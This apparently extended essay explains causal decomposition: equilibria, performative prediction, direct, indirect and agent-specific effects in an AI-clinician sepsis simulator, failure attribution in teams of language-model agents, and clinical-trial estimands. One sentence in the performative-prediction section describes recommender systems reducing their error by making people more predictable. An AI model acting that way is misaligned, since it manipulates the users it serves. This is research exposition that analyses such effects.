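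Take 0.1 as the chance of a rush in a town that expects nothing from the fuel agent. Once customers take the agent's silence as good news, the chance of a rush on a day without a notice falls to, say, 0.02. Expected disruption on a silent day drops from 0.6 hours to 0.12, so the effect of posting becomes

6.8 − 0.12 = 6.68 hours.

It was 6.2 hours before. The only change is in what customers can infer when there is no notice. The notice has the same wording, customers react to it in the same way, and the expected disruption on a day with a notice is still 6.8 hours.

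The figure of 6.68 hours is the post-policy answer, which applies when one notice fails to go out and customers don't know why. In a pre-policy comparison, everyone knows that the agent never warns anybody, so customers learn nothing from silence and the chance of a rush returns to 0.1. A day with a notice has 6.2 more hours of disruption than a day in that world. The difference of 0.48 hours is the disruption that customers' trust in the agent prevents on each day without a notice.

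These savings can outweigh the harm from the notices. If the agent posts on a fraction w of days, the town's average disruption is 6.8w + 0.12(1 − w) hours a day, against 0.6 in a town that expects no warnings. The agent's town has less disruption as long as w is below 0.48/6.68, or about 7%. An agent that posts on one day in twenty therefore reduces disruption overall, even though each notice adds 6.68 hours on the day it is posted.

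A stepwise penalty counts each notice against the agent but leaves out the benefit of reassurance on other days. If the agent responds by never posting, silent days stay at 0.12 hours only until customers realise that the warnings have stopped.

### Several equilibria, several answers

A rush on fuel can feed itself. If other people are rushing, the pumps may run dry, so it makes sense to join the queue. If everyone else stays at home, there is no need to go. The same town on the same day could therefore have two equilibria, one calm and one with a rush. Suppose this is true both with and without the notice. The effect of the notice then depends on which equilibrium the town reaches in each world:

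| | Calm without the notice | Rush without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Calm with the notice | 2 hours | −4 hours |
| Rush with the notice | 10 hours | 4 hours |

Knowing that the town rushed after the notice narrows the answer to 4 or 10 hours. Better information about the customers' preferences wouldn't narrow it further, because those preferences are compatible with both answers. To get a single number, the analyst has to add an equilibrium selection rule, which gives the probability that people end up in each equilibrium. Using the probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 can again give the average of 6.2 hours, but they have to come from outside the game.

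Without a selection rule, the analyst can report a range. Here it runs from −4 to 10 hours, so the analyst can't tell whether the notice did harm. An extra assumption can narrow the range. If the town would have reached the same kind of equilibrium in both worlds, the range is 2 to 4 hours. If the notice is so alarming that staying calm is no longer an equilibrium, the range is 4 to 10 hours.

Hammond and colleagues apply their method to the UK financial regulator's proposal to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In their simplified model, two firms compete for customers, 72% of whom are willing to switch firms at a cost of £38 in time and trouble. Before the ban, each firm charges new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Switching therefore saves exactly what it costs, and customers have no reason to prefer switching or staying. Depending on what each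 firm's customers choose, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch. After the ban, one firm charges all its customers £288 and the other charges £250, and either 0% or 43.2% of all customers switch.

The ban could therefore reduce switching by as much as 72 percentage points or increase it by as much as 43.2. The paper averages the equilibria with equal weights, gets a fall of 14.4 points, and counts the regulator's prediction of less switching as confirmed. But that conclusion depends entirely on the equal weights. Whichever equilibria one compares, though, the average customer ends up about £29 worse off, whereas the regulator had expected customers to gain.

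Economists have developed ways to calculate such ranges from data. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) searches for the equilibria that give the lowest and highest expected outcome under a new policy, then repeats the search for every set of preferences that fits the data. The final range covers all of these results. Many researchers instead pick a few equilibria to study. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (Canen and Song, 2019) argues that this choice can be hard to justify, and suggests favouring predictions that change little when the rule for selecting equilibria changes slightly. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) measures how far a prediction can move when other assumptions fail, such as the assumption that people pursue their goals optimally.

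### When old responses stop holding

Economists call the danger of relying on old decision rules the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated under one economic policy can fail to hold under another, because people base their decisions on the policy they expect. A forecaster who uses the old relationships after people learn of a policy change is assuming that they will act as if they didn't know about it.

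The old data are still useful in some cases. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, show when a forecaster can apply an observed relationship to a new policy. The change must be public, and the new conditions must be within the range the data cover. If there are several equilibria, people must also choose among them as they did before whenever the set of equilibria is the same. The data then include people who knew about such conditions and had already adapted to them. For the fuel agent, a forecaster would use records from similar towns where everyone knows there is no agent. Days when the agent is silent in a town that has one are a poor substitute, because customers there are responding to the silence.

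Canen and Song test the approach on a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport until 2014. In 2009, the economists Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer had used a game with several equilibria to predict the largest increase in each airline's presence if the law went. Canen and Song made their own predictions from the same old data, using a simple linear model and a more flexible one, and compared them with what the airlines did by 2015. The figures are changes in the share of 81 affected routes that each airline served, in percentage points:

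| Airline | Largest increase across equilibria | Old data, linear model | Old data, flexible model | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 46.3 | −3.0 | 12.8 | −4 |
| Delta | 49.9 | −2.3 | 17.4 | 46 |
| Southwest | 47.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| United | 14.7 | −0.9 | 4.3 | 0 |

No airline exceeded its predicted maximum, but American and Delta had almost the same maximum, and only Delta expanded. Predictions from the old data were accurate for Southwest and United but far off for Delta, perhaps because Delta had taken over another airline in the meantime. The method also doesn't cover policies that add or remove players or take away their options. Switching off an AI agent may be such a policy, if other people treat the agent as a player.

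### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine learning researchers study a version of this problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The paper replaces the usual fixed data source with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data people will produce once a model with settings θ is in use.

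A coin toss illustrates the idea. Each toss comes with a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the feature's own influence and ε is the strength of the reaction to the prediction. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and consider tosses with X = 1. Before anyone uses a model, heads comes up 60% of the time. A model trained on those tosses predicts 60%, but using it raises the frequency to 62%. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 62%, which raises the frequency to 62.4%, and so on until both settle at 62.5%. In general, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε).

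Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because retraining no longer changes it. Its predictions match the observed frequencies exactly, so checking its accuracy would reveal no error. Yet the prediction itself causes 2.5 of the 62.5 percentage points. An analyst who used the new data to represent the world without the model would miss this effect.

The model with the smallest error also differs from the stable one. It has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), so it predicts heads 66.7% of the time when the true figure is 63.3%. This exaggeration reduces the error because it moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the tosses easier to predict. A system that accounts for its own influence when minimizing its errors can therefore reduce them by making people more predictable, as the recommenders in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation did.

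Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and people's responses don't change too sharply with the model, and they show that it can fail otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that a method that learns continuously reaches stability under any distribution map if its average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model has only stopped changing in response to its own data, so its stability doesn't show what people would do without it.

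People's responses can also make a prediction less accurate, a case that *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) considers. For example, a warning of heart disease may lead to treatment that prevents it, and a forecast of queues at the pumps could keep drivers at home. The forecaster doesn't know in advance the distribution map, which describes how the data change with the model in use, and can learn about it only by using a model and seeing what happens. Past records therefore can't show how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

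These results prove that fixed response rules can mislead, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice. The experiments by Perdomo and colleagues started from real data but simulated how people would respond. Their theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is used, which isn't true when people learn from experience. After a run of false alarms, the probability that the fuel customers rush after a notice might fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If the probability without a notice is still 0.1, the same notice now adds 3.8 hours of disruption instead of 6.2.

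## How much of an effect passes through other people?

Suppose the fuel customers keep the same decision rule throughout, with a 0.1 chance of a rush without a notice and a 0.6 chance with one. The notice still causes disruption, both by adding hours whatever customers do and by making them more likely to rush. Separating these two effects requires considering worlds that could hardly occur, such as one where customers react to a notice that nobody posted.

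### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper first published in 2001, builds such worlds by taking the action from one history and everyone's reactions from another. For the fuel notice there are four combinations, with these expected hours of disruption:

| | Customers behave as after silence | Customers behave as after a notice |
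|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Notice | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The natural direct effect is the difference the action makes when everyone else behaves as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect is the difference other people's changed behaviour makes when nobody takes the action. Let Y(a, b) be the disruption with action a and customer behaviour b, and let B<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> be how customers would behave after silence and after a notice. Then

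direct effect = E[Y(1, B<sub>0</sub>)] − E[Y(0, B<sub>0</sub>)] = 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 hours,

indirect effect = E[Y(0, B<sub>1</sub>)] − E[Y(0, B<sub>0</sub>)] = 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0 hours.

The 2.2 hours is also what a path-specific objective charges the agent for the notice.

In one of Pearl's examples, a firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know the direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. A firm that wants to bluff, by letting the competitor believe in a decision that its own staff have secretly been told to ignore, needs to know the indirect effect. For the fuel company, the direct effect is what the notice would do if only station staff could read it, and the indirect effect is what a convincing rumour of a notice would do.

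These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from a controlled direct effect, for which the analyst fixes customers' behaviour at a chosen value. The notice's controlled direct effect is 2 hours if nobody rushes and 4 hours if everybody does. Its natural direct effect, 2.2 hours, is a weighted average of the two.

A natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only if the patient also takes aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because this patient would take no aspirin without the treatment. Its controlled direct effect is positive if a doctor makes sure that the patient takes aspirin with or without the drug. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because posting the notice still adds hours directly, whatever behaviour the analyst imposes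 on customers.

### The hour that needs both

The direct and indirect effects of the notice add up to 5.2 hours, one hour short of the total effect of 6.2. The missing hour comes from the 2AB term in Y = 2A + 6B + 2AB, which adds 2 hours when a notice and a rush coincide. The notice raises the chance of a rush by 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 × 2 = 1 hour.

Epidemiologists call this part mediated interaction. The formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it as the total effect of the notice minus the other two parts, or 6.8 − 3.6 − 2.8 + 0.6 = 1.0. It arises because the notice both helps to cause the rush and makes it worse. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate this with clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns female and can then produce offspring only by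 mating with another male. The males have no direct effect on the number of offspring, and the female has none alone, so the whole effect comes from the two together.

An effect can consist entirely of mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins affect the disease alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though it works.

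Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For the notice, the reverse change is to take the notice away while customers go on behaving as they would after one. Disruption falls from 6.8 hours to 3.6, so the reverse direct effect is −3.2, and

6.2 = 3.0 − (−3.2) = 3.0 + 3.2.

The shared hour is now part of the direct effect, which has grown from 2.2 to 3.2 hours because customers are more likely to be rushing. An analyst can equally well count that hour in the effect that passes through customers. James Robins and Sander Greenland did this in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. In their terms, the 2.2 hours are the "pure direct effect" and the remaining 4.0 hours are the "total indirect effect".

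So either 48% or 65% of the notice's effect passes through customers, and no further data about the town would show which figure is right. Which one to use depends on the purpose. If the company could post the notice and keep customers as calm as they would have been without it, it would avoid 4.0 hours. If customers were going to behave as they do after a notice anyway, perhaps because of a rumour, withholding the real notice would avoid 3.2 hours.

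### Effects through chosen agents

The notice involves one action and one round of reactions. In most settings, people respond, the agent acts again, and people respond again. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. An audit finds that recommending treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E may be the better treatment, or recommending it may have alarmed the clinician, who would then have stepped in with a different one. The total effect is the same in both cases, but the AI missed a better treatment only in the first.

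The agent-specific effect measures the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. It involves three worlds:

- In the alternative world, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds freely.
- In the reference world, the agent takes the action that it really took, or another action chosen for comparison.
- In the mixed world, the agent takes the reference action. The chosen agents make the moves they would have made in the alternative world, and all other agents make their moves from the reference world. The physical consequences follow from those moves.

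The agent-specific effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the reference world. If the reference is silence, the alternative is the notice, and the chosen agents are the customers, then the mixed world is the one with no notice and 3.6 hours of disruption. The customer-specific effect is then 3.0 hours, the same as Pearl's indirect effect.

A second version applies to a single recorded case, such as the day with a notice, a rush and 10 hours of disruption, and measures how silence would have changed it. Under the model with a single mood for the town, silence would have meant a 1/6 chance of a rush and an expected 1 hour of disruption. In the mixed world, where the notice is up but customers behave as if it weren't, the expected disruption is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 10 = 3.3 hours. Silence would therefore have saved an expected 9 hours, 6.7 of them because customers would have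 behaved differently.

For longer histories, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate the effect by the same abduction, action and prediction that produced the figure of 9 hours, with one extra run of the model:

1. Abduction: draw values for the noise that fit the recorded history.
2. Action: run the model with the alternative action and note what the chosen agents do. Then restore the original action, set the chosen agents' moves to the ones just noted, and set everyone else's to the recorded ones.
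3. Prediction: run the model again with the same noise and record the outcome.

The estimate is the average outcome over repetitions of this procedure with fresh draws, minus the outcome that occurred. Because the recorded history alone doesn't determine the answer, the estimate is reliable only under noise monotonicity, an assumption about how chance enters the model.

### Why following the arrows isn't enough

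Pearl had already generalised direct and indirect effects to path-specific effects, which count only the influence that travels along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that simply choosing the arrows that run through the clinician does not work when there is more than one round. A small extension of the fuel example shows why.

Suppose the notice goes up on a Friday when nobody rushes, so it causes 2 hours of disruption. A station manager never reads notices, but closes the pumps on Saturday if Friday was disrupted, which costs another 5 hours. The total effect is 7 hours, of which 5 come from the manager's decision. The analyst has to decide whether the arrow from the notice to Friday's disruption counts as part of the route through the manager:

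| Measure | Manager closes the pumps after a bad Friday | Manager never closes the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, without that arrow | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Path-specific, with that arrow | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Agent-specific | 5 hours | 0 hours |

Without the arrow, Friday stays calm in the calculation, so the manager sees no reason to close and the measured effect is zero. With the arrow, the 2 hours that Friday's customers lost count as passing through the manager, even if the manager does nothing. The agent-specific effect works because it takes the manager's response from one world and measures the consequences of that response in another. A path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it has to use the same Friday for both.

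In the sepsis version, a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different recommendation could change the patient's condition and so lead the clinician to take over a few hours later. A path-specific effect that holds the patient's condition at what it was under the AI's actual treatment would miss this influence on the clinician.

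Something similar happens with the AI's later recommendations. If an analyst froze them at their recorded values, the clinician would appear to respond to an AI that never adjusts. So in the alternative world, the AI and the clinician adjust to each other. The AI's recommendations return to their recorded values only afterwards, in the mixed world.

### A simulated clinician

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure on a sepsis simulator. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

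The clinician is also a program. The researchers computed its treatment choices from the simulator's true probabilities. They computed the AI's choices from an altered version in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse, so that the clinician would have reason to override the AI. A single number, the level of trust, sets how often the clinician overrides the AI, and at a trust level of 1 it always follows the AI.

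For each level of trust, the researchers generated 100 runs in which treatment failed. They then looked for changes to a single action, by the AI or the clinician, that would have avoided the failure with a probability of at least 0.8. This gave 9,197 alternative actions. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Since a total effect on a probability can't exceed 1, more than three-quarters of the effect of each of those actions ran through what the clinician would have done. An auditor looking only at total effects would have found that a different AI recommendation would probably have prevented the failure, and could easily have concluded that the AI picked the wrong treatment.

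The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician always followed the AI. Zero is correct because such a clinician contributes nothing of their own. The path-specific measure showed a weaker trend and was still positive for that clinician, which is the same error as attributing 2 hours to the manager who never closes the pumps.

The 40% figure covers only actions with a very large total effect in failed runs, so it isn't a rate for AI recommendations in general. The simulated clinician also behaves more simply than a person would, because its trust level is the same for every patient state and never changes, even after a string of bad recommendations. The simulation does show that a large total effect can pass mostly through someone else, even when that person accepts many of the AI's recommendations.

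The estimates also depend on the noise assumption, which requires the analyst to order the possible values of each variable. In the sepsis simulator, the researchers didn't know the right order, but five other randomly chosen sets of orders led to similar conclusions. In a simpler test, where six agents moved through a small network and the researchers knew the right order, using a wrong one could distort the estimates considerably.

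### Splitting the whole effect

The part of an effect that doesn't pass through agents should pass through the state of the world, such as the patient's condition. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) shows how to divide the total effect into parts that add up to it. The first part is the effect through all agents' later actions, including those of the agent whose action changes. For the rest, the paper uses a state-specific effect, which holds everyone's later actions fixed and lets the change act only on the world.

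Adding the two doesn't work, for the same reason that 2.2 and 3.0 don't add up to 6.2. On the recorded fuel day, silence would have saved 6.7 hours through customers' behaviour, and removing the notice but not the rush would have saved 4 hours. The total is 10.7 hours, but silence would have saved only 9. Here the sum is too large because both figures include the extra disruption that a notice and a rush cause together.

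The remedy is again to reverse one of the changes:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse state-specific effect.

The reverse state-specific effect is the effect of switching from the alternative action back to the original one while everyone continues to act as they would after the alternative. For the fuel day, this means putting the notice back up while customers stay as calm as they would have been without it, which raises disruption from 1 hour to 3.3 hours. The equation becomes −9 = −6.7 − 2.3. To prove the theorem, Triantafyllou and colleagues write the total effect as the alternative outcome minus the actual one, then add and subtract the outcome of the mixed world. They present the theorem as an extension of Pearl's to several agents acting over time.

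In one failed run of the sepsis simulator, the AI recommended antibiotics with mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the clinician agreed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes through the later choices of the AI and the clinician, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. Because the changed action is the clinician's, the 0.374 includes the clinician's own later decisions as well as the AI's responses.

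The researchers separate those using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. With two agents, each one's share is the average of the effect through that agent alone and the amount it adds to the effect through the other. In an invented example, the effect is 0.1 through the AI alone, 0.2 through the clinician alone and 0.4 through both. The AI's share is then (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 and the clinician's is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, which add up to 0.4.

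In the failed run, about 0.22 of the 0.374 goes to the AI and about 0.16 to the clinician's own later choices. The AI's share is 26.5% of the total effect of about 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI might be expected to foresee the patient's response but not the AI's. On that view, the clinician would carry 73.5% of the blame for the decision. Going from the calculated effect to blame depends on a judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen. If the hospital had trained its staff on how the AI reacts, the same numbers could support giving the clinician full blame.

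The researchers also ran the method on 600 failed runs, which yielded 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the AI and the clinician didn't add up to their joint effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always add up by construction. As trust rose, the clinician's share fell to zero and the AI's grew, matching the pattern in the earlier experiments.

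The part of the effect that runs through the patient's condition can be divided by time. The researchers score each later state by how much knowing the chance events at that moment would reduce the uncertainty about this part. In the single failed run, knowing what would have happened at step 13 removes nearly all of the uncertainty. Among 437 actions for which this part was large and uncertain enough to study, a few moments usually accounted for most of the score. If real cases are similar, an investigator could focus on reconstructing those moments.

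Dividing the effect among many agents takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups to evaluate doubles with each agent added. Triantafyllou and colleagues expect the method to suit small teams, such as a clinician with an AI, and point to sampling methods for larger ones. Someone analyzing the fuel notice would have to treat the town's customers as one agent or a handful of groups.

### The messenger's share

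A second test, which includes a language model, shows something odd about who receives a share. Two trained actors on a small board fetch and deliver coloured objects, following instructions from a language model called the planner. Actors lose points for crossing certain coloured squares, but lose fewer if they carry an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, both actors delivered pink objects. The researchers then forced one actor to disobey and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, while the other actor carried on as before.

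The disobedient actor's own later moves accounted for all of the effect that passed through agents. The other actor's share was zero because it hadn't reacted. The planner had reacted, but its share was also zero because its instructions don't move anything on the board. In another version, the researchers changed the planner's instruction so that the same actor picked up the green object because it was told to. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the actor and none through the state of the board.

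The radio presenter whom the fuel agent persuades to warn the town gets a share of zero, as the planner did. To find the presenter's share, the analyst builds a mixed world in which the presenter gives the warning but customers behave as if they hadn't heard it. Disruption in this world is the same as it would be without the warning, so the whole effect is assigned to the customers. This is a reasonable answer to the question of whose behaviour disrupted the fuel supply, but it doesn't show how the agent reached the customers. An investigator who wants to know that would do better to calculate the total effect of the broadcast.

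### Teams of language models

Mixed worlds are easier to build for language-model agents, because an operator can give a restarted agent a message from a different run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of these agents, includes the work of Triantafyllou and colleagues in the theory behind newer tools for tracing failures. One framework it describes uses Shapley values to find the responsible agents and causal discovery, which infers causal links from data, to find the critical steps.

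Several recent tools rerun the agents but measure only the total effect. C3, a method covered in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's decision, tries other messages from that agent, and measures how well the team then does. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to write several corrected versions of a step and reruns everything after it. A step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success, so trying more corrections can raise its score but never lower it. Neither measure distinguishes a message that was the mistake from one that led a teammate to make one.

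Shah explains that going further is hard because language models choose their words partly at random, so rerunning a conversation from an early step also redraws every later random choice. An irrelevant early step can then seem to matter, because rerunning it gives the decisive step another chance to go well. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which rerunning still clearly improves the result. This locates the point of no return, but the measured effect is a total effect. Isolating a direct effect would require the same random draws in both versions of the conversation, and it is unclear how to match them once the two texts have diverged. In the sepsis simulator, abduction solves this problem by reusing the noise from the recorded run.

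Researchers can also physically block a route. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) studied chains in which each agent bases its judgement partly on the previous agent's conclusion. The researchers showed some agents a small, coordinated set of real social media comments, which shifted their judgements. When later agents saw only the conclusions passed to them, the shift shrank by about half over two handoffs. More of the shift remained when every agent could see the comments.

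Because the comments were hidden from later agents, they could influence those agents only through the agent that had read them. This design comes close to measuring an indirect effect by experiment, and it needs no model of how the agents think. However, the agents almost never repeated the claims in the comments, so their messages would have shown a reader little sign of the influence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the general requirement in its title: to find out how an agent's history affected it, one has to run the agent again with a different history.

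## How does epidemiology handle people who react to a treatment?

Medical researchers cannot go back and see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment, so they give the treatment to one group and withhold it from another, ideally at random. The second group shows what would have happened to the first without the treatment. But patients and doctors keep making decisions after the trial begins, and those decisions may differ between the groups. For example, a doctor may give a second drug to a patient whose blood sugar stays high, and people who know they are vaccinated may go out more.

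### When the doctor steps in

*PIONEER 1* (Aroda, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2019) gave 703 adults with type 2 diabetes either a placebo or one of three daily doses of semaglutide tablets for 26 weeks. The main outcome was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. If a patient's blood sugar stayed above a set limit, the doctor could prescribe rescue medication, an additional drug to lower it. In the placebo group, 15.2% of patients received it, compared with 1.1% of those on the highest dose of semaglutide. Because the placebo group received it more often, rescue medication narrows the gap in HbA1c between the groups.

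The researchers reported two effects. When they used all the patients' final values, whatever else the patients had taken, the highest dose lowered HbA1c by 1.1 percentage points more than the placebo. They estimated that the difference would have been 1.4 points if everyone had stayed on their tablets and nobody had taken rescue medication. Rescue medication doesn't account for the whole gap, because the second estimate also assumes that nobody stopped taking the tablets.

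The trial followed a draft of an international guideline, which became final as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). Under this guideline, researchers must define the effect they want to measure, called the estimand, before the trial begins. The definition includes a strategy for each kind of intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after treatment starts and affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist. Each of the five strategies amounts to a different baseline for people's responses. In the last column below, the fuel customers' rush replaces rescue medication.

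| Strategy | What counts in the drug trial | Effect of the fuel notice |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Final blood sugar, whatever else the patient took | 6.2 hours |
| Hypothetical | Blood sugar as it would be if there were no rescue medication | 2 hours, if nobody can rush |
| Composite | Needing rescue medication counts as a treatment failure | Chance of failure rises from 10% to 60% |
| While on treatment | Blood sugar up to the moment of rescue | 2 hours, if these come before the rush |
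| Principal stratum | Blood sugar in patients who would not need rescue in either group | 2 hours, on the 40% of days that are calm either way |

Three of the strategies give 2 hours only because the notice adds the same 2 hours on every calm day. In a real trial, their results would usually differ.

A hypothetical strategy can refer to several different worlds. According to the guideline, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. For the fuel customers, the pumps could be locked or everybody could be calm. A path-specific objective counts 2.2 hours against the notice by using yet another hypothetical world, in which customers rush as often as they would if no notice had been given. Some scenarios are of little use to a regulator. For example, if patients stop taking a drug because it makes them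 ill, the effect it would have had if they had continued is a poor guide to what it will do for them.

A composite strategy makes sense when the response is itself a bad outcome. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a trial of a drug for nasal polyps. Patients who have surgery during the trial later have better nasal scores, so comparing final scores would make the drug's failure look like an improvement. The trial's researchers therefore counted surgery as a bad outcome.

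The principal stratum strategy requires knowing how the same patient would have responded in both groups. Under the model with a single mood for the town, customers stay calm with or without the notice on 40% of days, and the notice adds 2 hours. On 50% of days they rush only because of the notice, which adds 10 hours, and on the other 10% they rush either way and it adds 4. The average is 6.2 hours. But on a day with a notice and a rush, nobody can see whether customers would have rushed anyway. Comparing rush days that had a notice with rush days that didn't won't solve this, because most of the days in the first group would have been calm without the notice.

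Researchers disagree about which strategy should come first. In 2026, Troxel and colleagues recommended that medical journals print only treatment policy results in the main text, partly because hypothetical results describe a scenario that never happened. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) reply in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* that treatment policy results also depend on untestable assumptions once patients leave a trial, since researchers must then guess which drugs those patients went on to take. Three of the five authors work for drug companies, including the maker of semaglutide, and the hypothetical result makes that drug look better, but their point about missing data is sound. A treatment policy result also depends on local practice. *PIONEER 1* excluded three classes of drug as rescue medication, and semaglutide's advantage over a placebo would probably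 be smaller in a clinic with more effective rescue drugs.

### A response that changes the next treatment

The figure of 1.4 points is an estimate, because nobody observed how the rescued patients would have fared without rescue medication. Aroda and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the measurements taken before patients stopped their tablets or received rescue medication. Such estimates are difficult because a patient's blood sugar in week 14 partly results from the first treatment and also determines whether the doctor adds a second.

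The fuel agent can create the same problem. Suppose it looks at the pumps after customers have reacted, and can then send a follow-up message with the next tanker's arrival time, which halves whatever disruption there would otherwise be. It sends this message after 80% of rushes and on 10% of calm days. The operator has records of 1,000 days with a notice and 1,000 without, chosen by coin toss:

| First message | Customers | Days with follow-up | Hours per day | Days without follow-up | Hours per day |
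|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Rush | 480 | 5 | 120 | 10 |
| Notice | Calm | 40 | 1 | 360 | 2 |
| Silence | Rush | 80 | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Silence | Calm | 90 | 0 | 810 | 0 |

On days with a notice, disruption averages 4.7 hours with the follow-up and 4.0 hours without it. The follow-up looks harmful only because the agent usually sends it when there is a rush.

The usual remedy is to adjust for the rush by comparing only days on which customers behaved the same way. This correctly estimates the effect of the follow-up, which halves the disruption in every row, but not the effect of the notice. Without a follow-up, the notice adds 4 hours on days with a rush and 2 hours on calm days, and neither figure includes the notice's main harm, which is to make a rush more likely.

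Adjusting can also introduce an error. Suppose unrecorded road closures both provoke rushes and prolong disruption. A rush after silence is then more likely to have been caused by a road closure than a rush after a notice is. Comparing only days with a rush would therefore make silence look worse than it is.

The epidemiologist James Robins introduced a solution in 1986, known as the g-formula. It works like this:

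1. Choose a plan, such as "post the notice and never follow up".
2. Find how often customers rush after the plan's first message.
3. For each reaction, find the average disruption on days when the agent did what the plan requires.
4. Average these figures, weighted by how often each reaction occurs.

If A is the first message, B the customers' reaction, F the follow-up and Y the disruption, the expected disruption under a plan with A = a and F = f is

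Σ<sub>b</sub> P(B = b | A = a) × E[Y | A = a, B = b, F = f].

The formula compares follow-ups only between days with the same reaction, but it still lets the first message change how often each reaction occurs. A plan can also make the follow-up depend on what customers do:

| Plan | Calculation | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, never follow up | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 | 6.8 |
| Notice, always follow up | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 | 3.4 |
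| Notice, follow up only after a rush | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 | 3.8 |
| Silence, never follow up | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.6 |

With no follow-ups, the notice adds 6.2 hours. In the raw records, days with a notice average 4.36 hours and days without one average 0.36, a difference of 4.0 hours. This difference is the treatment policy effect, which includes the effect of the agent's usual follow-ups. The 6.2 hours are a hypothetical effect, like the 1.4 points for semaglutide.

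The g-formula assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to follow up and the later disruption. Unrecorded road closures don't bias the estimate unless they also affected that decision. The method also assumes that the agent sometimes did what the plan requires after each kind of reaction, and that customers will keep reacting as they did before. Customers may not do so if they learn that the agent has adopted a new plan.

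A related method gives weights to people instead of averaging over reactions. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes its use on the records of more than 6 million people in the US state of Georgia who received COVID-19 vaccines. People who catch the virus after their first dose may postpone the second, so an infection can both depend on how well the first dose worked and delay the second. Sorting people by the actual gap between their doses would put many of these early infections in the group with late second doses.

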